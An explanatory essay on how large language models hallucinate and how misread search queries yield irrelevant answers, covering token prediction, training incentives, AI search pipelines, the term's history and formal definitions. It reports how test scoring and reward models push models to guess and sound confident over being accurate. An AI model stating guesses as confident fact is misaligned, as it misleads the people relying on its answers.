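# What Counts as a Hallucination in Large Language Models, and How Misread Questions Produce Irrelevant Answers

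## How does a language model turn a question into an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. People say it hallucinates when it presents something wrong or invented as fact, which is roughly how Stanford HAI's *What are Hallucinations (in AI)?* defines the word. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none of them real. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) reported that people who looked up the word "disregard" on Google got an AI-written reply that treated it as an order.

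The same process produces both the invented titles and the reply to "disregard." The titles are fabrications, which are made-up content that passes for real. The reply is an irrelevant answer, one that does not address what the person asked, and definitions of hallucination differ on whether they include such answers.

### Tokens and prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text. A small program called the tokenizer splits the text into these chunks. It usually keeps common words whole, breaks rare words into pieces, and often gives punctuation its own tokens. The set of all tokens a model can use is its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

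Given a run of tokens, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token k) = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_k is the score of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software around the model then picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. At this level, answering a question is only continuing the text that starts with it.

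The random draw is one reason the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer in day-month format and only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three answers had the right format, which is typical because a model can learn the format of a date much more easily than the correct date.

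Any model that predicts the next token can also write text by this loop, but Kalai and Santosh Vempala pointed out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that prediction and writing have different standards. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it predicts well by spreading the probability over the whole year. If it then picks one of those dates and writes it as the answer, the answer is almost certainly wrong.

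### Training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the model gives slightly more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The model learns grammar, tone, the layout of legal citations and many facts because they all help it predict, but it learns them unevenly. Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, while a little-known person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in the text once or never.

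Kalai and colleagues turn this difference into a theorem. They imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors, with the model's own probabilities doing the sorting. The share of errors in what the model writes then has a floor:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This result holds even if every sentence in the training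 text is true.

Fluency, like spelling, is easy for a model to learn because every sentence in the training text shows how sentences are written, whatever its subject. The model can therefore write as smoothly about a dissertation it has no record of as about a famous one.

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with another question. Developers then train it to respond to requests, a stage called post-training. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. In some variants, an AI compares the answers, and others omit the separate reward model. Kalai and colleagues credit such methods with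 reducing some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Developers also train models on graded tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known result or writing a program that has to pass tests. They can also grade factual statements. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes how the model in AI Mode, the company's conversational search feature, is rewarded for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its source material supports.

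How a model's answers are graded affects what it learns. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores zero, so a developer who tunes a model for these scores tunes it to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, where answers that sound confident and fluent tend to receive high rewards, which can come at the expense of accuracy. Human judges plausibly have the same bias, because seeing which of two answers reads better is quicker than checking which is true.

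### Query, reading and intent

None of the three models in the dissertation test searched the web. AI search tools add that step, which can introduce new errors, starting with the search query.

The query is the words that a person types or speaks. The intent is what the person wants to find out or get done, and the words often don't make this clear. Google (2024), in its guidelines for the people who rate its search results, uses a middle term, "query interpretation", for one possible meaning of the words. It can be called a "reading" for short.

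Google has its raters sort the possible meanings of a query by how many searchers are likely to intend them. In American English, most people who search for "apple" mean the computer company, though many mean the fruit. For "mercury", the planet is a common meaning and a British aircraft from the Second World War is an unlikely one. Almost nobody who searches for "hot dog" means an overheated pet. The likely meaning also changes with place and time. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* gives the example of "football", which brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. Similarly, "iphone" meant a different phone in 2007 than in 2022.

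Even when a model interprets the words correctly, the user's intent can be unclear. For example, someone who types the name of a film may want showtimes or the cast.

A system misreads a question when it adopts a meaning the person did not intend. An ordinary page of search results can still be useful despite some misreading because it has room for several interpretations, and Google tells its raters that results for less common but reasonable interpretations are useful for that reason. A single written answer has less room. The system can mention a second interpretation or ask which one the person meant, but if it does neither, the answer's relevance depends entirely on one interpretation.

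### From the search box to the linked answer

The best-known AI search answer is the AI Overview, which Google shows above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes the overview, working with the company's ranking systems and database of facts. Google hasn't published every detail of this process, but the outline it has published is enough to follow a query through.

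The search engine first corrects spelling and matches synonyms. Google says it uses the context of the whole query to correct spelling, so it can fix even misspellings that are new to the system. Synonym matching means that a search for "change laptop brightness" will find a manufacturer's page on how to "adjust" brightness.

Google's systems also determine whether to show an AI answer. Google says it aims to show one when it adds something to the ordinary results and is likely to be good, and to withhold it on sensitive or fast-moving topics, but the company has not published its exact criteria. In a sample of trending American searches from March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for about 65% of the queries phrased as questions and for fewer than 10% of the others.

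The model then writes its own search queries, which the person normally does not see. In one form of this, which Google calls "query fan-out", the model might turn a query about fixing a lawn full of weeds into separate searches for herbicides, weed removal without chemicals, and prevention. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may turn a request for good restaurants "near me" into the search "top restaurants San Francisco", inferring the city from the user's internet address. It may also add the word "vegan" if the user has previously told ChatGPT that they are vegan.

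Rewriting a question as a search query is useful, but it can also commit the model to one reading of the question. In an example from Google's documentation for Gemini developers, the model turns "Who won the euro 2024?" into the search "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". UEFA is European football's governing body, so the search is only about football. Most people who ask the question mean football, but European handball also held a Euro in 2024, which France won. For a handball fan who asked the same question, the model would search for the wrong tournament. When Google explained in May 2024 why AI Overviews go wrong, it listed "misinterpreting queries" first.

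Once the searches are written, the system retrieves relevant documents, and the model writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. For an AI Overview, the documents are web pages that Google's ranking systems select from its search index. The system usually adds text from the documents to the model's input, along with the question.

The model still writes its answer one token at a time, as before, but the text it continues now includes the documents found by the search. If they include a match report that names Spain as the winner, "Spain" becomes a far more probable next token than it would be from training alone. This lets the model answer questions about events later than its training text. The documents shift the probabilities towards what they contain, but the model is still predicting each token rather than copying out facts. If the search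 was for the wrong thing, the documents make an answer about that thing more probable.

The system adds links last. In Google's example, the answer has two sentences, one on Spain's 2–1 win over England and one on its record fourth title. The system links the first sentence, characters 0 to 56 of the answer, to an Al Jazeera page and the second to a page on UEFA's site. AI Overviews are also meant to let readers trace every claim to a page. Such links help a reader check whether the page supports the sentence, but not whether the sentence answers the question. Both links would look correct to the handball fan, even though the answer is about football.

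### Two meanings of "confident"

Google's 2025 account of its AI search features refers to confidence in two senses. Google says AI Overviews are meant for queries where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", which is an estimate of how good an answer will be. It also says AI Mode may sometimes "confidently present information that is inaccurate", where "confidently" describes how the answer is written.

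Assertiveness is how certain a statement sounds. "This is certainly the case" is more assertive than "this might be the case", whatever "this" is. Researchers can measure assertiveness without knowing whether the statement is true. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a language model score each statement from 0 for hesitant to 1 for leaving no room for doubt. An answer with no hedges sounds certain simply because it is stated flatly, as most reference text is.

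Confidence as an estimate is a probability, which can be obtained from a model in several ways. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The first was the probability the model assigned to each of the options A to D, and the second was how often it gave the same answer when the question was repeated. For the third, the researchers asked the model to state its confidence as a number. For the fourth, they converted the hedging words in its answers into probabilities, using native speakers' judgements.

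Such a number is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. The assigned probabilities were the best calibrated and the stated numbers the worst, with repeated sampling and hedging words in between. So a model's parameters can hold better information about its reliability than its words convey. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, across 30 models, the confidence a model reported on an item was on average only weakly related to its internal confidence, although the link was stronger on easier items. Prompts that cued a confident attitude raised the reported numbers without bringing them closer to the internal ones.

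Hedging words are also difficult because readers do not hear them as numbers. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers for the lowest and highest confidence a phrase might express, the two differed by about 23 percentage points on average. Japanese speakers gave lower values to high-certainty phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

Assigned probabilities are also harder to interpret outside multiple-choice tests, because in free writing the model divides probability among wordings as well as facts. "Spain won" and "The winner was Spain" make the same claim, but each gets only part of the probability. Researchers get around this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely the answers are spread across the groups. This gives a fair idea of how consistently the model answers "Spain". But if every sample starts from the same search for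 "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", the samples will agree with one another without answering the handball fan's question.

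## Where did the word "hallucination" come from, and how did its meaning widen?

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception with no external cause. Computer scientists have borrowed the word several times since 1982, at first for things other than false statements. In work on text, it meant that a program had misread its input or produced output that wasn't based on it, while in work on images it meant filling in detail, often on purpose.

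### A misreading in 1982

The oldest use anyone seems to have traced concerns FRUMP, a program that skimmed and summarised news wire stories. According to *Abstracts of Current Literature* (1980), FRUMP had a "sketchy script" for each kind of situation it could handle. The script contained predictions about what the article would report, and the program looked for a reading of the text that satisfied them. This was much simpler than working out a text's meaning from scratch, but it could go badly wrong when the article was about something else. For example, an article about a scandal that "shook the capital" might fit a script for earthquakes.

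In his 1982 Cambridge thesis, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, John Tait called this problem "the hallucination of matches". Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, quotes his explanation that FRUMP found a text that fitted its expectations, "regardless of what the input text actually says". Tait did not consider a system robust if it did this without any sign of difficulty. He wrote that it would probably be better for the program to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

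The problem Tait described is much closer to the AI Overview for "disregard" than to an invented dissertation title. Later researchers, though, appear to have started using the word independently of him.

### Filling in detail

Image researchers used "hallucination" for something they wanted. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to clean up fingerprint images, in which sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and false bridges join one ridge to another. He planned to first build a neural network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, which would give it the right "vocabulary" of outputs. He called this stage "hallucination". Then he would modify the network so that a noisy image of a real fingerprint produced a clean pattern close to the original.

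*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes an algorithm for enlarging faces that are too small to make out in surveillance images. For each point in the blurred face, the algorithm found the most similar point in a collection of sharp training faces and copied its fine detail. It then computed an image that fitted both the copied detail and the blurred original. The result could have 64 times as many pixels as the input, and Baker and Kanade described the added pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". They pointed out with some pride that eyebrows and lips appeared in the output even though the input held little evidence of them. The method suited only faces, and on miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation.

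Computer vision researchers also later began to use the word for a type of mistake. Before that, it had "more positive meanings" in the field, according to a survey footnote quoted in *Hallucination vs Confabulation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In image captioning, where a program describes a picture in words, the mistake is to mention an object that the picture does not contain. The caption is judged only against the picture, so mentioning a dog is an error if the picture shows just a sofa.

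### Translation and summaries

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation systems sometimes produced text "completely untethered from the source material" and called such translations hallucinations. Later papers usually cite this work as Lee et al., after co-author Katherine Lee. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, treat its notion of hallucination as the original one, although Tait and Mjolsness had used the word more than thirty years before the 2018 paper.

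Researchers can provoke these failures by making a slight change to a source sentence, such as a misspelling or different capitalization, and looking for cases where the translation becomes much worse. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, distinguish these from "natural" hallucinations, which occur without tampering and are hard to study because they are rare. In both cases the translation contains content detached from the source. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, likewise describe outputs "unrelated to the source text".

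None of these descriptions mentions falsehood. If a system receives a German sentence about a late train and writes "Paris is the capital of France" in English, the output is fluent and true, but it is still a hallucination in the translation researchers' sense. The term's first meaning in machine translation was output unrelated to the input, so counting irrelevant answers as hallucinations is not a recent loosening of the term.

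The precedent has limits, because a source sentence determines nearly everything its translation should contain, whereas a question leaves most of its answer's content open. Guerreiro and colleagues also say that hallucinations in translation differ from those in summarisation or question answering.

Researchers working on summarisation applied a stricter standard. According to Liu and colleagues, Maynez and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. For example, if an article about a company's new factory never says where the company has its head office, a summary that correctly places the head office in Leeds contains a hallucination, even if the rest of the summary is good. In translation, the word had usually meant that the output was unrelated to its source, but it could now apply to a few words in an otherwise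 relevant text. Researchers also began to call unsupported additions "extrinsic" hallucinations and statements that contradict the document "intrinsic" hallucinations.

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which became a standard definition. They thought the psychological term fit because hallucinated text seems to be based on a real context, much as a hallucination feels real.

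### Chatbots and false statements

A chatbot often has no source document. If someone asks for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, nothing in the question can contradict the answer, so it is natural to compare the answer with the facts. People were using "hallucination" to mean factual errors before ChatGPT. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that models could "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it defined as "confident statements that are not true".

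ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, made the word common. In April 2023, Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu (2023), in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting*, described its usual meaning as incorrect claims that the training material does not directly support. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, thinks the term blurred because a huge public suddenly began using it for many different problems, so two users might not mean the same thing by it. Researchers have also kept extending the term. Liu and colleagues describe a test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) in which an action can count as a hallucination if it does not fit the instructions or the situation.

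### What the surveys of usage found

Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), they found that the definition of "hallucination" varied from paper to paper, and that researchers defined the term differently from how affected users experienced the problem. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki and colleagues (2024) searched fourteen bibliographic databases and also found no consistent usage.

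Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, studied how researchers ask people to identify hallucinations. They screened 12,418 papers from 2019 to 2024 and examined 64 such evaluations in detail. Five papers gave no definition. Some definitions were hard to apply, including one that gave the same score to a text with a single incorrect item and to gibberish.

Most of the evaluations compared the output with the input. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and in eleven it was unclear what the judges should compare the output with. So the older sense was still the main one in this kind of research two years after ChatGPT appeared, while the public mostly meant false statements. This is partly because 31 of the 64 evaluations were of summaries, where the judges have a document in front of them. Only six were of question answering, where the standards varied most.

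### Confabulation, bullshit and other names

Many critics dislike the word because it implies a mind. The linguist Emily Bender objects that a language model does not perceive anything. Others suspect a commercial motive. The writer Naomi Klein argued that by using the word, the AI industry admits that its products fail but still promotes its favourite myths about them. Pearson distrusted this explanation because he found it so satisfying, so he went back to the early papers. He found that researchers were using the word decades before anyone had a chatbot to sell, so marketers did not invent it, though it may well be useful to them.

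The most clinical alternative is "confabulation", which NIST, the US standards agency, prefers. In medicine, it describes people who fill a gap in memory with an invented account that they believe. The term fits the invented dissertation titles well and does not involve perception, but it still describes a machine in terms of human memory and belief. It also fits a misread question poorly, because a system that gives a handball fan the football result has not invented anything.

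The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term. Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and tries to hide it, a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Bergstrom and Ogbunu proposed the word for chatbots in 2023, and the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed the case in "ChatGPT is bullshit" in 2024. According to Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?*, the three philosophers call a language model at least a "soft bullshitter" because its designers built it to produce text that looks human-written, not to track the truth.

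In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, their Scientific American article for general readers, the three philosophers say that the word "hallucination" suggests a failed attempt to represent the world, when ChatGPT never makes the attempt. They say it bullshits "even when it says true things". Furze thinks the choice of word affects which remedies people look for. Better sources might fix a model that hallucinates, but if the model bullshits, they can make its output more accurate without changing the underlying process.

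The argument is correct that the same process produces a model's true and false statements. But if that makes everything a model writes bullshit, people still need another word for the parts that are wrong.

The claim that nobody built these systems to track the truth is also harder to defend now that companies such as Google train models with rewards for accurate, supported statements. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that such rewards change what a model writes without making it care about truth. Even so, indifference to truth does not explain the answer the handball fan got, in which every sentence is true and has a source.

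In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three names as "mental metaphors" borrowed from human perception, thought and action, and argue that none of them helps anyone understand a chatbot's factual mistakes. Bender and her collaborators suggest "undesirable output", a term with no psychology in it, and point out that the difference between a good and a bad output exists only for the reader. The term would cover an irrelevant answer, but it would also cover one that is rude or much too long, so a reader would learn little from it about what went wrong.

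### Caulfield's objection

Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check online sources, is less worried about the metaphor than about how many things the word now covers. He calls the term "nearly worthless" in a passage quoted in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025). He says it first described models making things up out of nothing, and then people began to use it for any error or imperfect summary.

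One of his examples comes from Google's AI Mode, which usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally repeated it. Willison points out that the wrong answers accurately summarized web pages that were themselves wrong, so the model had invented nothing. Caulfield's remedy is to ask the model to look further, for instance by requesting the evidence for and against a claim. An invented source calls for a different first step, which is to check whether the source exists.

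Caulfield is right that the word has spread too far if it covers every mistake. The tests that translation and summarisation researchers used would not have counted a faithful summary of a mistaken page as a hallucination. But his history is too simple, because Tait and the translation researchers applied the word to output that was disconnected from its input, whether or not any of it was made up. Someone could accept Caulfield's complaint and still have good precedent for calling an answer to the wrong question a hallucination.

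### Too late to replace

The usual reply to critics of "hallucination" is that the word is already established. Furze agrees with much of the case for "bullshit" but keeps "hallucination" because people search for it and most of the technical literature uses it. Pearson, who wants the current usage dropped, concedes that it may be too late. He would prefer to revive the image researchers' sense, in which all of the output is hallucinated and some of it happens to be useful. Like "bullshit", that sense would leave the errors without a name of their own.

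Of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues screened, 1,405 mentioned "hallucination", about one in nine, and the share was rising fast. This wide use is a reason to keep the word, but it doesn't help decide what the word should mean. Schmidtová and colleagues ask researchers to reuse published definitions where they can, to state what they compare an output with, and to specify whether a statement must contradict that standard to count as a hallucination or merely go beyond it.

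## How is a hallucination defined precisely?

Liu and colleagues give an example in which someone shows a language model the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. They think a summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a question-answering researcher might not, because the reply is true.

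Most precise definitions of hallucination compare the model's reply with one of four things: facts about the world, a document in the model's input, the model's training data, or the state of an environment, such as a web page the model is operating.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with the material in the model's input. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" as the opposite of hallucination. Some researchers had treated the source document as the "facts", which made the two terms equivalent, so Ji and colleagues use "factuality" only for agreement with world knowledge.

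According to *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), a faithfulness hallucination is any output inconsistent with its source, even if the output is true. A factuality hallucination is any false claim, whatever the source says. The reply about Holmes is therefore a faithfulness hallucination but not a factuality one.

Output can also be faithful to its source but false. In February 2025, a Google AI Overview cited as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts this as a hallucination, using the word for plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. The overview apparently repeated its source accurately, so a check for faithfulness alone would not have caught the error.

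Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations with a news summary. If an article says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts it, so the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, the addition is extrinsic, because the article never mentions China and so neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

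Extrinsic hallucinations that happen to be true can be useful as background. But in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined were wrong, so a reader at the time could fairly assume that an unsupported statement in a summary was false. That assumption is probably less safe now, because even in 2020 the pretrained models had the highest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true.

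The "source" also varies by task. It can be an article, a table of basketball scores or the earlier turns of a conversation. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition for question answering, but researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes faithfulness and factuality the same thing again.

Later researchers classified both as types of hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a scheme in which faithfulness hallucinations include answers that depart from the user's instructions or the context, and answers that contradict themselves.

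### The training data as the standard

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating factual errors as a type of hallucination. They redefine an "intrinsic" hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the input. They redefine an "extrinsic" hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute.

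Some examples therefore change category. The correct but unsupported statement that a company's head office is in Leeds is an extrinsic hallucination in Ji's survey, but it would be intrinsic under Bang and colleagues' definition, which includes statements that do not appear in the source. The table shows how their scheme applies to three of their own examples.

| Answer | True of the world? | Fits the supplied document? | Fits the training data? | Verdict |
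|---|---|---|---|---|
| In late 2024, a model with training data up to September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo | No | No document | Yes | Not a hallucination |
| A document says the 2024 Games were in Cape Town; asked where the document puts them, the model says Paris | Yes | No | Probably | Intrinsic hallucination |
| A model describes Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist | No | No document | No | Extrinsic hallucination |

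They separate the two problems mainly because judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to agree on. They also think the remedies differ. Having a model decline to answer when it is uncertain will reduce hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, while giving it current documents can make more of its answers factually correct.

Under this definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is not hallucinating. Bang and colleagues accept this, since they require only that some part of the training data support the answer. The definition is also hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so the researchers' test uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. A language model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, and any answer that is wrong or unverifiable counts as a hallucination.

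A wrong answer that the model learned from another website would also count as a hallucination, although the definition should exclude it. So in practice the test is close to a factuality test, restricted to facts the model has probably seen. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a definition that fits the test better, based on the knowledge a model "is expected to have encountered" in pretraining.

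In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) also excludes outdated knowledge, such as that of someone who has learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true. He uses "hallucination" only for false memorisation, where the model contradicts a fact in its training data, and false generalisation, where it draws a wrong conclusion about something the data did not cover.

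*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports it. By this definition, if a model guessed Adam Kalai's birthday correctly without having seen it, the right answer would be a hallucination. This makes some sense, since the model's next guess will probably be wrong. But the person who asked could not detect the problem by checking the date, which is how most people would look for a hallucination.

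### A framework that leaves the standard open

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination has the same parts, usually unstated, and that researchers who disagree have filled them in differently. They name the parts in a framework so that researchers can state them, but do not choose between the standards above.

The reference world, W, is what the evaluator treats as true. Formally, W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier dialogue, and R is a set of rules for which states and histories can occur together. In chess, a state is a position on the board, a history is the moves that led to it, and the rules are the rules of chess. W can be as simple as one news article. It differs from a "world model", which usually means an AI system's internal picture of its surroundings. The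 evaluator checks that picture against W.

The view, V(W, x), is the part of W available to the model when it receives the input x. It can be empty. If someone asks a model without web access who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the model has no official records to consult. An answer of Haruki Murakami is still false, because the records show that Jon Fosse won.

The conflict policy, P, determines which source prevails when two contradict each other. For example, P might rank a retrieved document above what the model learned in training.

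The evaluator then splits the output y into claims, written C(y), each of which can be checked separately. A truth function gives each claim c one of three labels:

T_{W,P}(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}

The output hallucinates if at least one label is "false":

y hallucinates ⇔ T_{W,P}(x, c) = false for some c in C(y)

This rule does not include the view, but the view helps explain errors, since a model that can see more of W has less to guess. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests based on the framework, describes an agent looking for a configuration file. The agent might find the file when it has the full directory listing, make up a path when it has only part of the listing, and give a different wrong path when an old log contradicts what it can see.

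### How the verdict can change

One of Liu and colleagues' worked examples is a summary of an article about an invented company, TechCorp. The article says quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and that the chief executive blamed supply problems. The model's summary says TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that the chief executive praised its strong performance.

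Here W is the article, and P makes it the only source of truth. The revenue figure is true, but the claims about expectations and praise are false, so the summary contains hallucinations. Labeling the praise claim false is debatable, because an executive can blame suppliers for a shortfall and still praise the company. A cautious evaluator might mark that claim "unknown".

Suppose the newspaper made a mistake and analysts had actually expected $2.0 billion. The claim "exceeded expectations" is still false if W is the article, but it is true if W is the real forecasts and results. A one-sentence summary that gave only the revenue and this claim would contain a hallucination under the first choice of W but not the second. The full summary would contain one under both choices if the chief executive had not actually praised the company, because one false claim is enough.

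In the Sherlock Holmes example, changing P alone can change whether the reply is a hallucination. Suppose W includes both the supplied sentence and general knowledge, which conflict over whether Holmes has an address. If the supplied sentence overrides general knowledge under P, "Holmes has no real address" is false and the reply is a hallucination. If general knowledge overrides the sentence, the claim is true and the reply is not a hallucination. Either policy could be sensible. Someone testing reading comprehension wants the Baker Street address, but a tourist hoping to visit Holmes might find the correction more useful.

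In the last example, an agent's task is to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent tries to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and writes that it is clicking Submit to complete the payment. W is the page's underlying code, and under P the code overrides the instruction. The page has no "submit-btn" button, so the agent has hallucinated one.

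If the policy let the user's instruction override the page, the claim "there is a Submit button" would count as true. That would be a poor policy for a payment form, since the click would still fail. A change in W is more plausible. If the site had replaced its Submit button a minute earlier, the agent's claim would be true of the old page and false of the new one, so the evaluator would have to specify which version counts.

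Liu and colleagues use this example to separate hallucination from other failures. An agent that correctly identifies which buttons exist can still choose a bad action, which is a planning error, or ignore the goal, which is a failure to follow instructions. Neither is a hallucination, because the agent is not wrong about what the page contains.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, also consider agents in an environment but define hallucination much more broadly, including faulty plans, subtasks in the wrong order and misunderstandings of the user's goal. This makes the survey a useful catalogue of agent failures. But if a misunderstood goal and an imaginary button both count as hallucinations, someone who learns that an agent "hallucinated" does not know whether to rewrite the instruction or give the agent a better view of the page.

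### Any departure from the right answer

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, wanted a definition simple enough to support a mathematical proof. They imagine a function f that gives the only correct output, f(s), for each input s. A model h passes through a series of states as it trains, written h[0], h[1] and so on. It hallucinates with respect to f if, for every state i, there is some input s for which

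h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

This definition applies to a whole model, whereas Liu and colleagues' rule applies to a single output. Under this definition, any difference from f counts as hallucination, whether or not the wrong output is plausible, confident or even a factual claim.

The proof uses a technique called diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list all the states of all the models in a set, and all the possible inputs. They then construct an f that disagrees with each model state at least once. A small version with yes-or-no answers looks like this:

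| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| f | no | no | yes |

The "correct" answer to input 0 is the opposite of model 0's answer, the correct answer to input 1 is the opposite of model 1's answer, and so on, so every model in the list is wrong on at least one input. The list can be infinite, provided a computer program could generate it. To show that each model makes infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues choose f so that its answer to input i differs from the answers of models 0 through i. Model 2, for example, is then wrong on input 2 and every later input.

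The proof relies heavily on the breadth of this definition. Because any difference between a model's output and f counts as a hallucination, and f can be any computable function, the proof can use as its "truth" a function constructed only to differ from the models' outputs. This shows that no model can learn every possible f, but not that birthdays or football results form an f that models cannot learn.

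Xu and colleagues do give more concrete cases, such as listing every string of length n that can be written with two characters. There are 2^n of them, so a model whose running time grows only as a power of n cannot finish the list when n is large. This is a real limit, but it seems odd to call an unfinished list a hallucination. Their general theorem also does not cover AI search answers because, as they acknowledge, it does not apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, for instance from a search engine.

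Bowen Xu objects that the definition treats every error as a hallucination and allows only one correct output per input. If f(s) is "Spain won", then "The winner was Spain" counts as a hallucination, and so does "I don't know", unless f(s) is those words. Ziwei Xu and colleagues say that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, but their formal definition makes no exception for one.

A list of acceptable answers is better than a single one, but correct responses can still be marked wrong if the evaluator compares wording. Li and colleagues define a hallucination as any response outside the set of "canonical" answers to a query. They admit that a response with the right meaning would count as a hallucination if its wording was not in the set. The same response would not be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' framework, because all its claims would be true.

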